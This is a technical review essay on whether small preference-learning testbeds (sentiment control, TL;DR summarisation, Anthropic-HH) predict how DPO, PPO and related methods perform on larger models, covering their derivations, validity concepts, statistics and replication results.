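# Do small preference-learning tests predict results on large models? Sentiment control, TL;DR summarisation and Anthropic-HH

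## What does it mean for a small test to predict a training method's performance?

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a training method uses many thousands of these marks to make good responses more likely. Developers apply preference learning late in training, when the model can already continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

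Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for this step. Comparing them on a large model takes a lot of compute, so most papers use a small *testbed*, meaning a fixed combination of dataset, starting model, baselines and scoring rule. Three became standard: steering film reviews towards positive sentiment, summarising Reddit posts, and answering single messages from a dialogue dataset that Anthropic released. A result has *external validity* to the degree that it holds in other settings. Here, the question is whether a method that wins on these testbeds also wins on larger models and harder tasks. Answering it requires knowing what the methods do and what should carry over.

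### From preference pairs to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic three-stage pipeline before proposing an alternative. The first stage is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. The fine-tuned model then writes two responses to each prompt $x$, and a labeller picks one. The chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ form a *preference pair*.

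A pair records who won and nothing about the margin. To turn such records into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It gives every response a hidden quality $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference in quality:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

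Two equally good responses each win half the time. A quality lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both qualities doesn't change these chances, and this property makes DPO possible.

A *reward model* estimates the hidden quality. It is typically the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, and its training makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising

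$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In the last stage the reward model stands in for the labeller. The model in training, the *policy* $\pi_\theta$, starts as a copy of the SFT model, and a second, frozen copy serves as the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy should earn high scores without drifting far from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

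The *KL divergence* measures that drift. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalised. Without a penalty, the policy could produce strange text unlike any in the comparisons the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningless, or collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

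Text comes in discrete tokens, so gradients of this objective cannot pass directly through the sampled responses. The standard solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each score. PPO then shifts probability, in limited steps, towards responses that did better than expected. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that must be in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts the expected score. PPO is an *online* method because it learns from responses that the current policy generates during training, whereas an *offline* method learns from a fixed set of responses.

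### How DPO removes the reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) is offline, and it aims at the same objective with far less machinery. Its derivation takes four steps.

The first is a known result about the objective above. For any reward $r$, the best possible policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

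Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows why. The objective can be rearranged into the KL divergence between the policy and this distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. The divergence is smallest when the policy equals the distribution. However, $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is infeasible to compute in practice because it is a sum over every response the model could write.

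Next, solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses and cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains two language models and no separate reward. The last step is to train the policy so that this formula fits the labelled pairs. Write $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the amount by which the policy has raised a response's log-probability above the reference model's. The loss is then

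$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

This is an ordinary classification loss. Each gradient step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with more weight on pairs the model orders wrongly. Every pair starts with weight one half, because the policy starts out equal to the reference model, and pairs then count for less as the policy learns to order them correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate. Lambert notes that training can lower the probability of both responses, provided the rejected one falls further, because the loss depends only on the gap between them.

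Several variants followed. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) softens the target so that the policy does not overfit to noisy labels. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) also drops the reference model, and it combines the usual supervised fine-tuning loss with a small penalty on the rejected response.

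In theory, PPO and DPO have the same optimum, given unlimited data and labellers who follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the derivation cannot show which one trains the better model. Any difference comes from finite data, whose responses the policy learns from, and how well each optimiser works in practice, and experiments have to measure these effects. The differences may be modest, since Lambert thinks the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

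### Fair comparison, meaningful score, wider reach

Suppose a group trains one copy of a one-billion-parameter model with DPO and another with PPO on Reddit summaries, and a judge prefers the DPO model's summary 60% of the time. This percentage is a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's response to a baseline response. Concluding from this win rate that the group should use DPO can go wrong in three ways.

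A small test lacks *internal validity* if the comparison was unfair, because something other than the difference in method may have caused the difference in score. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation across machine learning and found recurring failures, most often baselines tuned less carefully than the new method. In metric learning, a branch of image recognition, much of the apparent progress shrank to marginal differences once researchers gave every method the same network and tuning budget. Scores can also depend on how an algorithm is implemented, so a paper that reports beating PPO has shown this for one implementation of PPO. When three implementations of TRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, were compared on one task, the best reached an average reward of nearly 2,000 and another reached 500.

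The score may not measure what it is meant to measure, which is a problem of *construct validity*. Liao and colleagues describe classifiers that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-ray images but had learned to spot chest drains, the treatment for the condition, which appeared in most of the positive training images. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20% on the clinically relevant cases. Similarly, if a judge prefers long summaries, the win rate partly measures length. The concept being measured can also be unclear. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that, of those that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition. Its example from alignment is "harmlessness". Comparing small models with large ones adds another problem, because a measure that is valid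 in one condition may not measure the same thing in another, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). A judge that correctly ranks a small model's clumsy summaries may be responding to something else when every summary is fluent.

Only then does external validity come in. The comparison was fair, the score means what it should, and the question is whether the result holds elsewhere. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give this an exact form. Call everything that goes into training a model its recipe, $\psi$. The effect of a change $a$ (say, replacing PPO with DPO) on an outcome $y$ (say, the win rate) is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, and they write it $\tau(a,y;\psi)$. A small experiment with recipe $\psi'$ is externally valid for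 the large model if

$$\tau(a,y;\psi) = \tau(a,y;\psi')$$

König and colleagues next point out that no number of small experiments can establish this equality, because the left side concerns a model that nobody has trained. Somebody has to run at least some comparisons at the larger size. König and colleagues do cite successes, such as a 67-billion-parameter model whose performance its developers predicted accurately from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But the record is strongest for pretraining loss, a smooth quantity that measures how well a model predicts text. It is much more mixed for other outcomes, and in research on choosing training data, small models stopped predicting results well when other training settings changed. A win rate after preference learning is more like these outcomes than like pretraining loss. Most published comparisons of preference methods use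 models of 0.5 to 34 billion parameters, so claims about the largest current models are extrapolations that need evidence beyond the small runs.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, so it makes little sense to call a testbed itself valid or invalid. The summarisation test may support the claim that DPO would also win on other Reddit posts. A claim about news articles needs evidence that the result is stable across datasets, and a claim about summarisation in general needs an argument that Reddit posts are a fair sample of what people summarise. The test is further still from supporting the claim that DPO "aligns models better". The paper borrows the image of a bridge with several spans to explain that an inference fails if any one of its steps does.

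### What might carry over

People who say that a small test's result "generalises" can mean at least three things. They may mean that the size of a gain will carry over, so that if DPO beat the SFT model by ten points in the small test, it will do the same with a large model. They may mean that the ranking will hold, so that if DPO beat PPO in the small test, it will do so again by some margin. Or they may mean that the explanation will still apply, for instance that DPO won because it avoids the errors of a separate reward model.

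König and colleagues' equality concerns size, which is the strictest demand. The ranking is usually enough for choosing a method, and it also holds up better than size, at least in computer vision, where researchers have studied the question longest. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to compare image classifiers through the 2010s. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt its test set from scratch, accuracy fell by 11 to 14% but the order of the models stayed the same. *ImageNot* (2024) went further, using a dataset built to be as different from ImageNet as possible. Six well-known architectures trained on it from scratch ranked the same as on ImageNet, with roughly the same improvement from each model to the next. A small test can also stand in for a large one. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, largely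 agree with those on ImageNet, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The essay's central claim is that rankings are the main thing that carries over from benchmarks to other settings.

This is encouraging for small testbeds, but classifying photographs is very different from preference learning, and the architectures in those studies differed a great deal. AlexNet, the oldest of the six, beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points in 2012. Preference methods often differ by only a few points, so their rankings are easier to upset. Even in vision, rankings do not always hold. Liao and colleagues cite a study in which models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to do better on chest X-rays. For language models, according to the Max Planck essay, adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can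 change the order of the leaders.

A small test can correctly predict the size of a method's gain, its rank among other methods, or the explanation for the gain without predicting the other two. When experts relabelled ImageNet so that a picture could have several correct labels, the ranking of models stayed largely the same, but the gains between them shrank. A gain could also stay the same while the ranking changes. For example, DPO might keep its ten-point gain over the SFT model at a larger size while PPO's gain rises from eight points to fifteen.

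Researchers can rank two training methods correctly but explain the ranking poorly, as happened when PPO replaced TRPO. They credited PPO's new update rule, but Liao and colleagues describe a later study which found that PPO's code also contained several refinements, such as better initialisation and reward scaling. Adding these to either algorithm helped more than switching from TRPO to PPO. PPO still won when both algorithms had the refinements and when neither did, so the ranking was right, but most of the gain came from the refinements. An explanation can also remain true when the ranking changes. If IPO wins on noisy labels because it resists overfitting, that explanation may still be true even if IPO loses on a clean dataset, where there is little noise to resist.

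### Measuring noise and agreement

Before asking whether a result carries over, one should check that there is a result. If a judge compares responses on $n$ independent prompts and the method wins a share $p$ of them, the *standard error* of the win rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a 60% win rate on 256 prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.24/256} \approx 0.031$, or about 3 points. A rough 95% interval is two standard errors either way, from 54% to 66%. This is entirely above 50%, so the method has beaten its baseline. If a rival scores 55% against the same baseline on another 256 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so the five-point gap could easily be luck. A gap of that size would need roughly 780 prompts per method to reach two standard errors. Using the same prompts for both methods usually helps, because hard prompts then lower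 both scores. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The formula accounts only for random variation in which prompts are sampled. A second training run with another random seed may give a different model, and adding prompts doesn't correct a biased judge. Variation between training runs is easier to measure with small models, since the compute for one run at 70 billion parameters is enough for many at one billion.

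The other tool compares whole rankings. *Spearman's rank correlation* is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. With $n$ methods, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between method $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Take five invented methods, ranked on a small test and then on a large model, with two possible outcomes:

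| Method | Small test | Large model, outcome 1 | Large model, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | | 0.8 | 0 |

In outcome 1 the squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$, a high correlation even though the small test picked the wrong winner. In outcome 2 they add up to 20 and $\rho$ is 0, although four of the five methods kept their relative order and only A collapsed. With so few methods, a high correlation can also arise by chance, since 8 of the 120 possible orders of five methods give 0.8 or more.

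Small differences in how a test is run can change how it ranks models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings of language models with those of HELM, an established evaluation project, on the same benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten of them. On four others, which required free-form answers to match a label exactly, it was 0.25, probably because HELM included worked examples in the prompt and the paper's tests did not. The comparison covered only three models, so swapping two adjacent models in one ranking is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

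## What are the three testbeds and what did they first show?

OpenAI researchers built the first two testbeds, in 2019 and 2020, to show that human comparisons could improve a language model's writing. Anthropic collected the data for the third while building an assistant. The testbeds became a way to rank training algorithms in 2023, when Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on all three, though none was designed for that purpose. Papers proposing new methods still use the same setup, often with the same starting models.

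### Sentiment control

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-2 a passage of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and had it write the next 24, aiming for a positive, happy continuation. They ran the task with and without human labellers, and today's sentiment-control testbed developed from the version without them.

In that version, a classifier replaces the human labeller. Ziegler and colleagues trained a small network to tell positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones, and used its log-odds as the reward. A text that the classifier gives a 90% chance of being positive gets a reward of $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$, and one with a 50% chance gets 0. Whenever training required a human choice, they chose the text with the higher score. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated choices, PPO did nearly as well as with direct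 access to the classifier.

Researchers know the true reward in the sentiment task, so they can test the optimiser alone. In ordinary RLHF, a disappointing policy may come from a bad reward model or a weak optimiser, and it is hard to tell which. To estimate the optimal policy's reward, Ziegler and colleagues sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by $\exp(r/\beta)$, the factor in the formula for that policy. (The estimate works only near the reference model, because further out the continuations with the most weight are too rare to appear in a sample.) After 2 million training continuations, PPO's reward was still well below this optimum at the same KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap. PPO can therefore do poorly on this task simply because training stopped too early, a possibility to consider when DPO beats it.

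In the version with human feedback, labellers picked the best of four continuations. About 5,000 choices were enough to train a model whose continuations labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time on 1,024 test passages. In 77% of comparisons, they also preferred its continuations to those of a model trained on the classifier's score. That score was therefore a rather poor substitute for what people meant by positive, at least when a product-review classifier was used to grade fiction.

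Agreement among people was also low. Members of the research team chose the same continuation about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and agreed with the hired labellers about 40% of the time.

The version with a classifier probably caught on because the texts are short, a small model is enough, the labels are free and unlimited, and the score is exact. Later papers mostly use IMDb film reviews instead of books, and an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier to rate the text.

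### TL;DR summarisation

People who write long posts on Reddit often add a short summary under the heading "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to summarise these posts. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time. Labellers still preferred its summaries to the posters' own in 96% of cases. A baseline that copied the first three sentences of the post beat the trained model 55 to 45. Checking for copying is a fast way to check accuracy, and the researchers concluded that their labellers had been evaluating something other than the quality they had in mind.

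The same paper contains an early example of a result that did not carry over between testbeds. Researchers can collect all the human choices on the original model's outputs, or they can keep collecting them on the policy's outputs as it trains. The two methods did equally well on sentiment, but on TL;DR the model trained with continued collection won 64% of comparisons. The measurements were noisy, though. The model trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, and Ziegler and colleagues warned that training runs varied considerably and were expensive to repeat with human raters.

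Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, rebuilt the task with better labels. They cut about 3 million posts to 123,169, keeping only posts from forums that a general reader can follow and whose own summary had 24 to 48 tokens, so that length would affect the judgements less. Labellers saw two summaries and chose the one that better conveyed the post to somebody who could not read it. The team trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% (± 2%) of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% (± 4%) of the time. The labels are about as consistent as the task allows, but people still disagree on roughly a quarter of the pairs.

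Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit posts over the more usual CNN/Daily Mail news articles because copying works too well on news, where their labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary. Copying baselines did poorly on the Reddit posts, although they had done well in 2019 on posts from the same source. The length limit was tighter this time, but the most likely cause is the labelling, which shows how much a ranking can depend on who judges the summaries and how they are instructed.

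People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback with PPO to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Some of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rate against the posters' summaries by about 5 points, and length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and its supervised counterpart. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

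Two other results from Stiennon and colleagues shaped later work. When they trained policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. They also tested their Reddit-trained models on news articles without further training, and the summaries were nearly as good as the human references. Transfer to news became a standard extra check.

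The labels for the study took thousands of hours of work, and reinforcement learning on the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. The released dataset of 64,832 comparisons let other researchers skip the labelling, and made TL;DR the natural place to test a method intended to eliminate the computation spent on reinforcement learning.

### Anthropic-HH

The third testbed is much broader. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At every turn, the worker saw two possible responses and chose one. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for advice or for help with a piece of text, and chose the more helpful and honest response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model into harmful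 responses, a practice known as red-teaming, and chose the *more* harmful one, so training has to treat the response they rejected as the preferred one.

| Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| An early assistant model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several samples (most often 16), picked by a preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
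| Models trained with RLHF and updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |

Only about 27% of the comparisons in Anthropic-HH concern harm, so training on the full mixture is mostly training for helpfulness. Nearly all of the harm comparisons are between two responses from the weakest model.

The HH labels are also noisier than those for TL;DR. Bai and colleagues deliberately left "helpful" and "harmful" undefined and let workers follow their intuitions. They selected workers by spot-checking their writing and measured agreement only afterwards. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time on some 320 examples, compared with 77% for TL;DR and 50% expected by chance, although Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample was unusually hard. Workers also did little fact-checking and often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

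Red-team conversations get worse by design, because they always continue from the worse response. Bai and colleagues thought this useful for exploring bad behaviour but "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior", and they advised anyone training a harmless model to collect conversations in which users mostly choose the better response. The two halves of the data also conflict. A preference model (their term for a reward model) trained mainly on one half did much worse than chance on the other. Mixing the halves mostly solved this, and larger preference models handled the mixture better.

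RLHF on this data lowered the scores of Anthropic's small models on ordinary language benchmarks, but raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when they answered without worked examples. Researchers who tested only small models would have concluded that RLHF damages a model's abilities. In a footnote to the paper that introduced the dataset, Bai and colleagues warned that work on small models alone could mislead if "naively extrapolated to larger models". The finding concerns the effect of RLHF as a whole and does not show that the ranking of two methods changes with model size.

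HH became popular because it is large and public, covers whatever people chose to ask about, and has a focus on harmlessness that appeals to safety researchers. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) observe that researchers often rely on a few public preference datasets, and they chose HH as one of four to study because it is so widely used. They found that its paired responses are far more alike than those in UltraFeedback, a newer dataset in which AI models wrote and rated the responses. This similarity made little difference to reward models of a billion parameters or more. But when they deliberately flipped some of the labels, the confidence of reward models' predictions fell faster with HH than with most of the other datasets, which suggests that HH's labels were noisier to begin with.

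### DPO on sentiment

Rafailov and colleagues used sentiment control to measure how well DPO optimises, TL;DR summarisation to test whether it works on real human labels, and Anthropic-HH to test whether it works in open dialogue.

| | Sentiment | TL;DR | Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) | GPT-J (6 billion) | Pythia (2.8 billion) |
| Prompt | First 2 to 8 tokens of a film review | A Reddit post | A single user message |
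| Who labelled the pairs | A sentiment classifier | People | People |
| Responses in the pairs | Written by the starting model after SFT | Written by a similar model | Written by much larger models |
| Score | True reward against KL divergence | Win rate against the poster's summary | Win rate against the chosen response |
| What stood for PPO | PPO, with learned and with true reward | PPO from the same SFT model | The best of 128 samples |

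For sentiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews. They had tried smaller default models, but the text was poor and the rewards were somewhat inaccurate. The fine-tuned model wrote four completions for each of 25,000 review openings, and the classifier scored them. Four completions make six pairs, so this gave 150,000 preference pairs.

They then did 22 training runs, giving each method a range of settings for how far the policy could drift. The target KL was 3, 6, 9 or 12 for PPO, and $\beta$ was 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5 for DPO. After every 100 training steps they measured the average true reward on test prompts and the KL divergence from the reference model. Plotting reward against KL divergence gives a *frontier*, the most reward a method earned at each amount of drift. This is fairer than comparing rewards alone, because almost any method can earn more reward by drifting further.

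DPO had the best frontier by a wide margin, earning more reward than PPO at every level of drift. It also beat versions of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's score instead of a learned reward model, which Rafailov and colleagues rightly present as especially notable. PPO is supposed to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. If a DPO policy earns more reward than a PPO policy with the same KL divergence, it does better on this objective for every value of $\beta$, so the PPO policy was not at the maximum of its own objective. Errors in the reward model could explain this when the reward is learned, but these versions of PPO trained on the true reward, so the shortfall came from PPO's failure to optimise.

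How much this counts in DPO's favour depends on why PPO failed. Rafailov and colleagues argue that PPO's gradients vary a lot unless a value model accurately predicts the expected reward, and that value models are hard to train. DPO doesn't need a value model. If this explains the result, DPO has a real advantage in being easier to optimise, which might well carry over to other tasks. But PPO may instead have needed better settings or more training, as it did in 2019, and that would give no reason to expect the same ranking elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues tested both an off-the-shelf implementation of PPO and their own improved version, with normalised rewards, further tuning and batches of 1,024 samples, but the experiment still can't separate the two explanations.

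The set-up also suited DPO. An offline method does best when its pairs resemble the policy's own outputs, and here the reference model generated all of them. Unlike human labels, these contained no mistakes, because the higher-scoring completion was always marked as preferred.

### DPO on summaries and dialogue

The TL;DR experiment is the fairest of the three. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model and learned from the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. GPT-4, instructed to favour precise, concise summaries, compared each output with the summary the poster had written. In a small check by Rafailov and colleagues, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

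Each method produced summaries at several *temperatures*, which control how random the output is. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, DPO won about 61% of comparisons. PPO won about 57% at temperature 0, its best setting. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untrained model, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of *best-of-N* sampling, in which the SFT model writes N responses and a reward model picks one.

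A four-point lead is small. A gap between 61% and 57% would need about 1,200 prompts per method to reach two standard errors, or fewer if both methods share the prompts. But Rafailov and colleagues had hardly tuned DPO's $\beta$, so DPO might have scored higher with more tuning. The robustness to temperature is arguably the more useful result, since it does not depend on one close comparison.

They then gave both models news articles from CNN/Daily Mail, which neither had trained on. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written reference summaries and PPO won 26%, so DPO stayed ahead and its lead grew from four points to ten. At a temperature of 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. Both models now lost to the reference summaries most of the time. The experiment is a narrow test of external validity because the task, the models and the judge all stayed the same. Rafailov and colleagues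 called the result initial evidence and asked for a more comprehensive study.

The sentiment test alone did not predict that a weaker baseline in the same paper would fail on summaries. Rafailov and colleagues included *unlikelihood* training, which is roughly DPO without its weighting of the pairs, in the sentiment runs. On Reddit posts it produced summaries that repeated the word "when" dozens of times, and they left it out of the comparison there.

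The dialogue experiment used single-exchange conversations from the HH test set. No SFT model existed for this task, so the researchers made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses and then applied DPO to it. GPT-4 compared the results with the chosen responses in the dataset. DPO was the only method needing little compute that improved on those responses. It also matched or beat best-of-128 sampling, which takes far too much compute for ordinary use because it generates 128 responses to every message.

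This comparison contains no working PPO model. Rafailov and colleagues downloaded one that others had trained on HH, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the base Pythia-2.8B model, which had no preference training. The downloaded model was probably also the larger of the two, since its name suggests about 6 billion parameters. Its poor performance points to a problem with that particular model or how they prompted it, and is very weak evidence about PPO in general.

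They therefore treated best-of-128 as a "rough proxy" for PPO, because both methods optimise the same reward and the TL;DR results supported the substitution. The first reason is only partly convincing. Best-of-128 chooses among responses that the SFT model already writes, whereas PPO changes the model and can move it towards responses that would almost never appear in 128 samples. That could make PPO better, or worse if it learned to exploit errors in the reward model. The second reason holds only if a relationship seen on summaries also appears in dialogue, and whether results carry over between tasks is what needs testing. The HH experiment supports the claim that DPO improves on supervised fine-tuning and competes with a compute-heavy sampling method, but not a ranking of DPO above PPO in dialogue.

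The test also does not measure harmlessness, although HH stands for "helpful and harmless". GPT-4 was instructed only to choose the more helpful response. If a red-team message requested help planning a robbery, GPT-4 could therefore prefer the response that helped. A high win rate is evidence only about helpfulness in single exchanges.

None of the models had more than 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left models "orders of magnitude larger" to future work. They also noted that GPT-4's win rates depended on the wording of its instructions, and wondered whether a slight decline late in DPO's training on HH indicated over-optimisation, which Stiennon and colleagues had found with PPO. The early case for DPO over PPO nonetheless rested on the sweep on sentiment, the four-point lead on TL;DR and the comparison with a stand-in for PPO on HH.

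### The same tests in 2025 and 2026

Three years later this setup is still in use, sometimes almost unchanged. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes a way of choosing which preference pairs to train on and tests it by following the 2023 pipeline, with GPT-2-large on IMDb and Pythia-2.8B on HH, where the method selects from a pool of 160,800 pairs. As before, the paper uses IMDb because the task is more realistic than a toy problem and still has a well-defined reward.

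*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a variant of DPO meant to make training more stable. It uses Pythia-2.8B on both HH and TL;DR, with the batch size, learning rate and temperatures of the DPO paper, and adds a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the usual KL penalty with another measure of drift. It reuses TL;DR, HH and the extra check on CNN/Daily Mail, and adds a set of programming problems.

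Old testbeds are worth keeping because ready-made SFT models are free to download, the runs need little enough compute to repeat, and a familiar set-up should make results easier to compare across papers. Comparisons are still less reliable than they look, because the judges and data differ. The 2023 experiments used GPT-4 as the judge, while the pair-selection paper uses GPT-4.1 and the sharpness paper GPT-5-mini, so a 60% win rate in one may not mean the same as 60% in another. For HH, the Wasserstein paper trains on 112,000 examples and includes conversations of several turns, whereas Rafailov and colleagues tested on single exchanges.

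Sometimes the scoring rule differs too. In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested their variant of DPO with GPT-2-large on IMDb and Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on HH. They scored it by KL divergence and by how often the policy's implied reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. The ranking measure shows how well a model sorts existing responses, but a model that does this well doesn't necessarily write good ones. To evaluate written responses, they used AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, where an offline variant of PPO did better than ordinary DPO.

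*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of these recent papers for judging the old models because it tests a newer one alongside them. It introduces a method that adjusts a model's internal activations as it runs, without changing its weights. The method was tested with GPT-2-large on IMDb, and with GPT-J and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TL;DR. On GPT-J, the SFT model's summaries beat the human references 44% of the time and the DPO model's did so 62% of the time, very close to the 61% that DPO scored in 2023. On the Llama model, the figures were 71% and 85%. DPO helped on both, but the Llama model did better after SFT alone than GPT-J did after DPO.

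The choice of model mattered more for their own method, which has two settings. One adjusts the activations throughout, and the other adjusts them only while the model reads the prompt. On GPT-J, adjusting throughout was clearly better, scoring 62% against 53%. On the Llama model, it scored 79% against 83%. With 512 posts per model, the four-point deficit on Llama could be luck, but the nine-point lead on GPT-J certainly did not carry over. The task was the same and the two models are close in size, but they differ in age, pretraining and fine-tuning. A researcher who had tested only on GPT-J, as in the 2023 experiments, would have had no reason to doubt that lead.

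## Did DPO's win over PPO survive replication?

In 2024 several groups trained new models with DPO and PPO on TL;DR or HH, and some added harder tasks. Most found PPO ahead, but its lead on TL;DR and HH was usually small, and in one paper DPO beat it by a wide margin on HH. The largest gaps were in competitive programming, where DPO made models worse than they were after supervised fine-tuning alone.

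These groups changed the starting model, the PPO code and often the judge used in the 2023 experiments, so disagreements between their results could have several causes. None of them repeated the sentiment control experiment.

### Getting PPO to work on TL;DR

Rafailov and colleagues' PPO model's summaries beat the posters' own 57% of the time, but a better PPO model might have won more often. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's TL;DR pipeline from scratch with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used a single learning rate for every stage, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good one at each, and trained every model with four random seeds. GPT-3.5 preferred their best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own nearly 80% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the 57%,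 because the judge was different.

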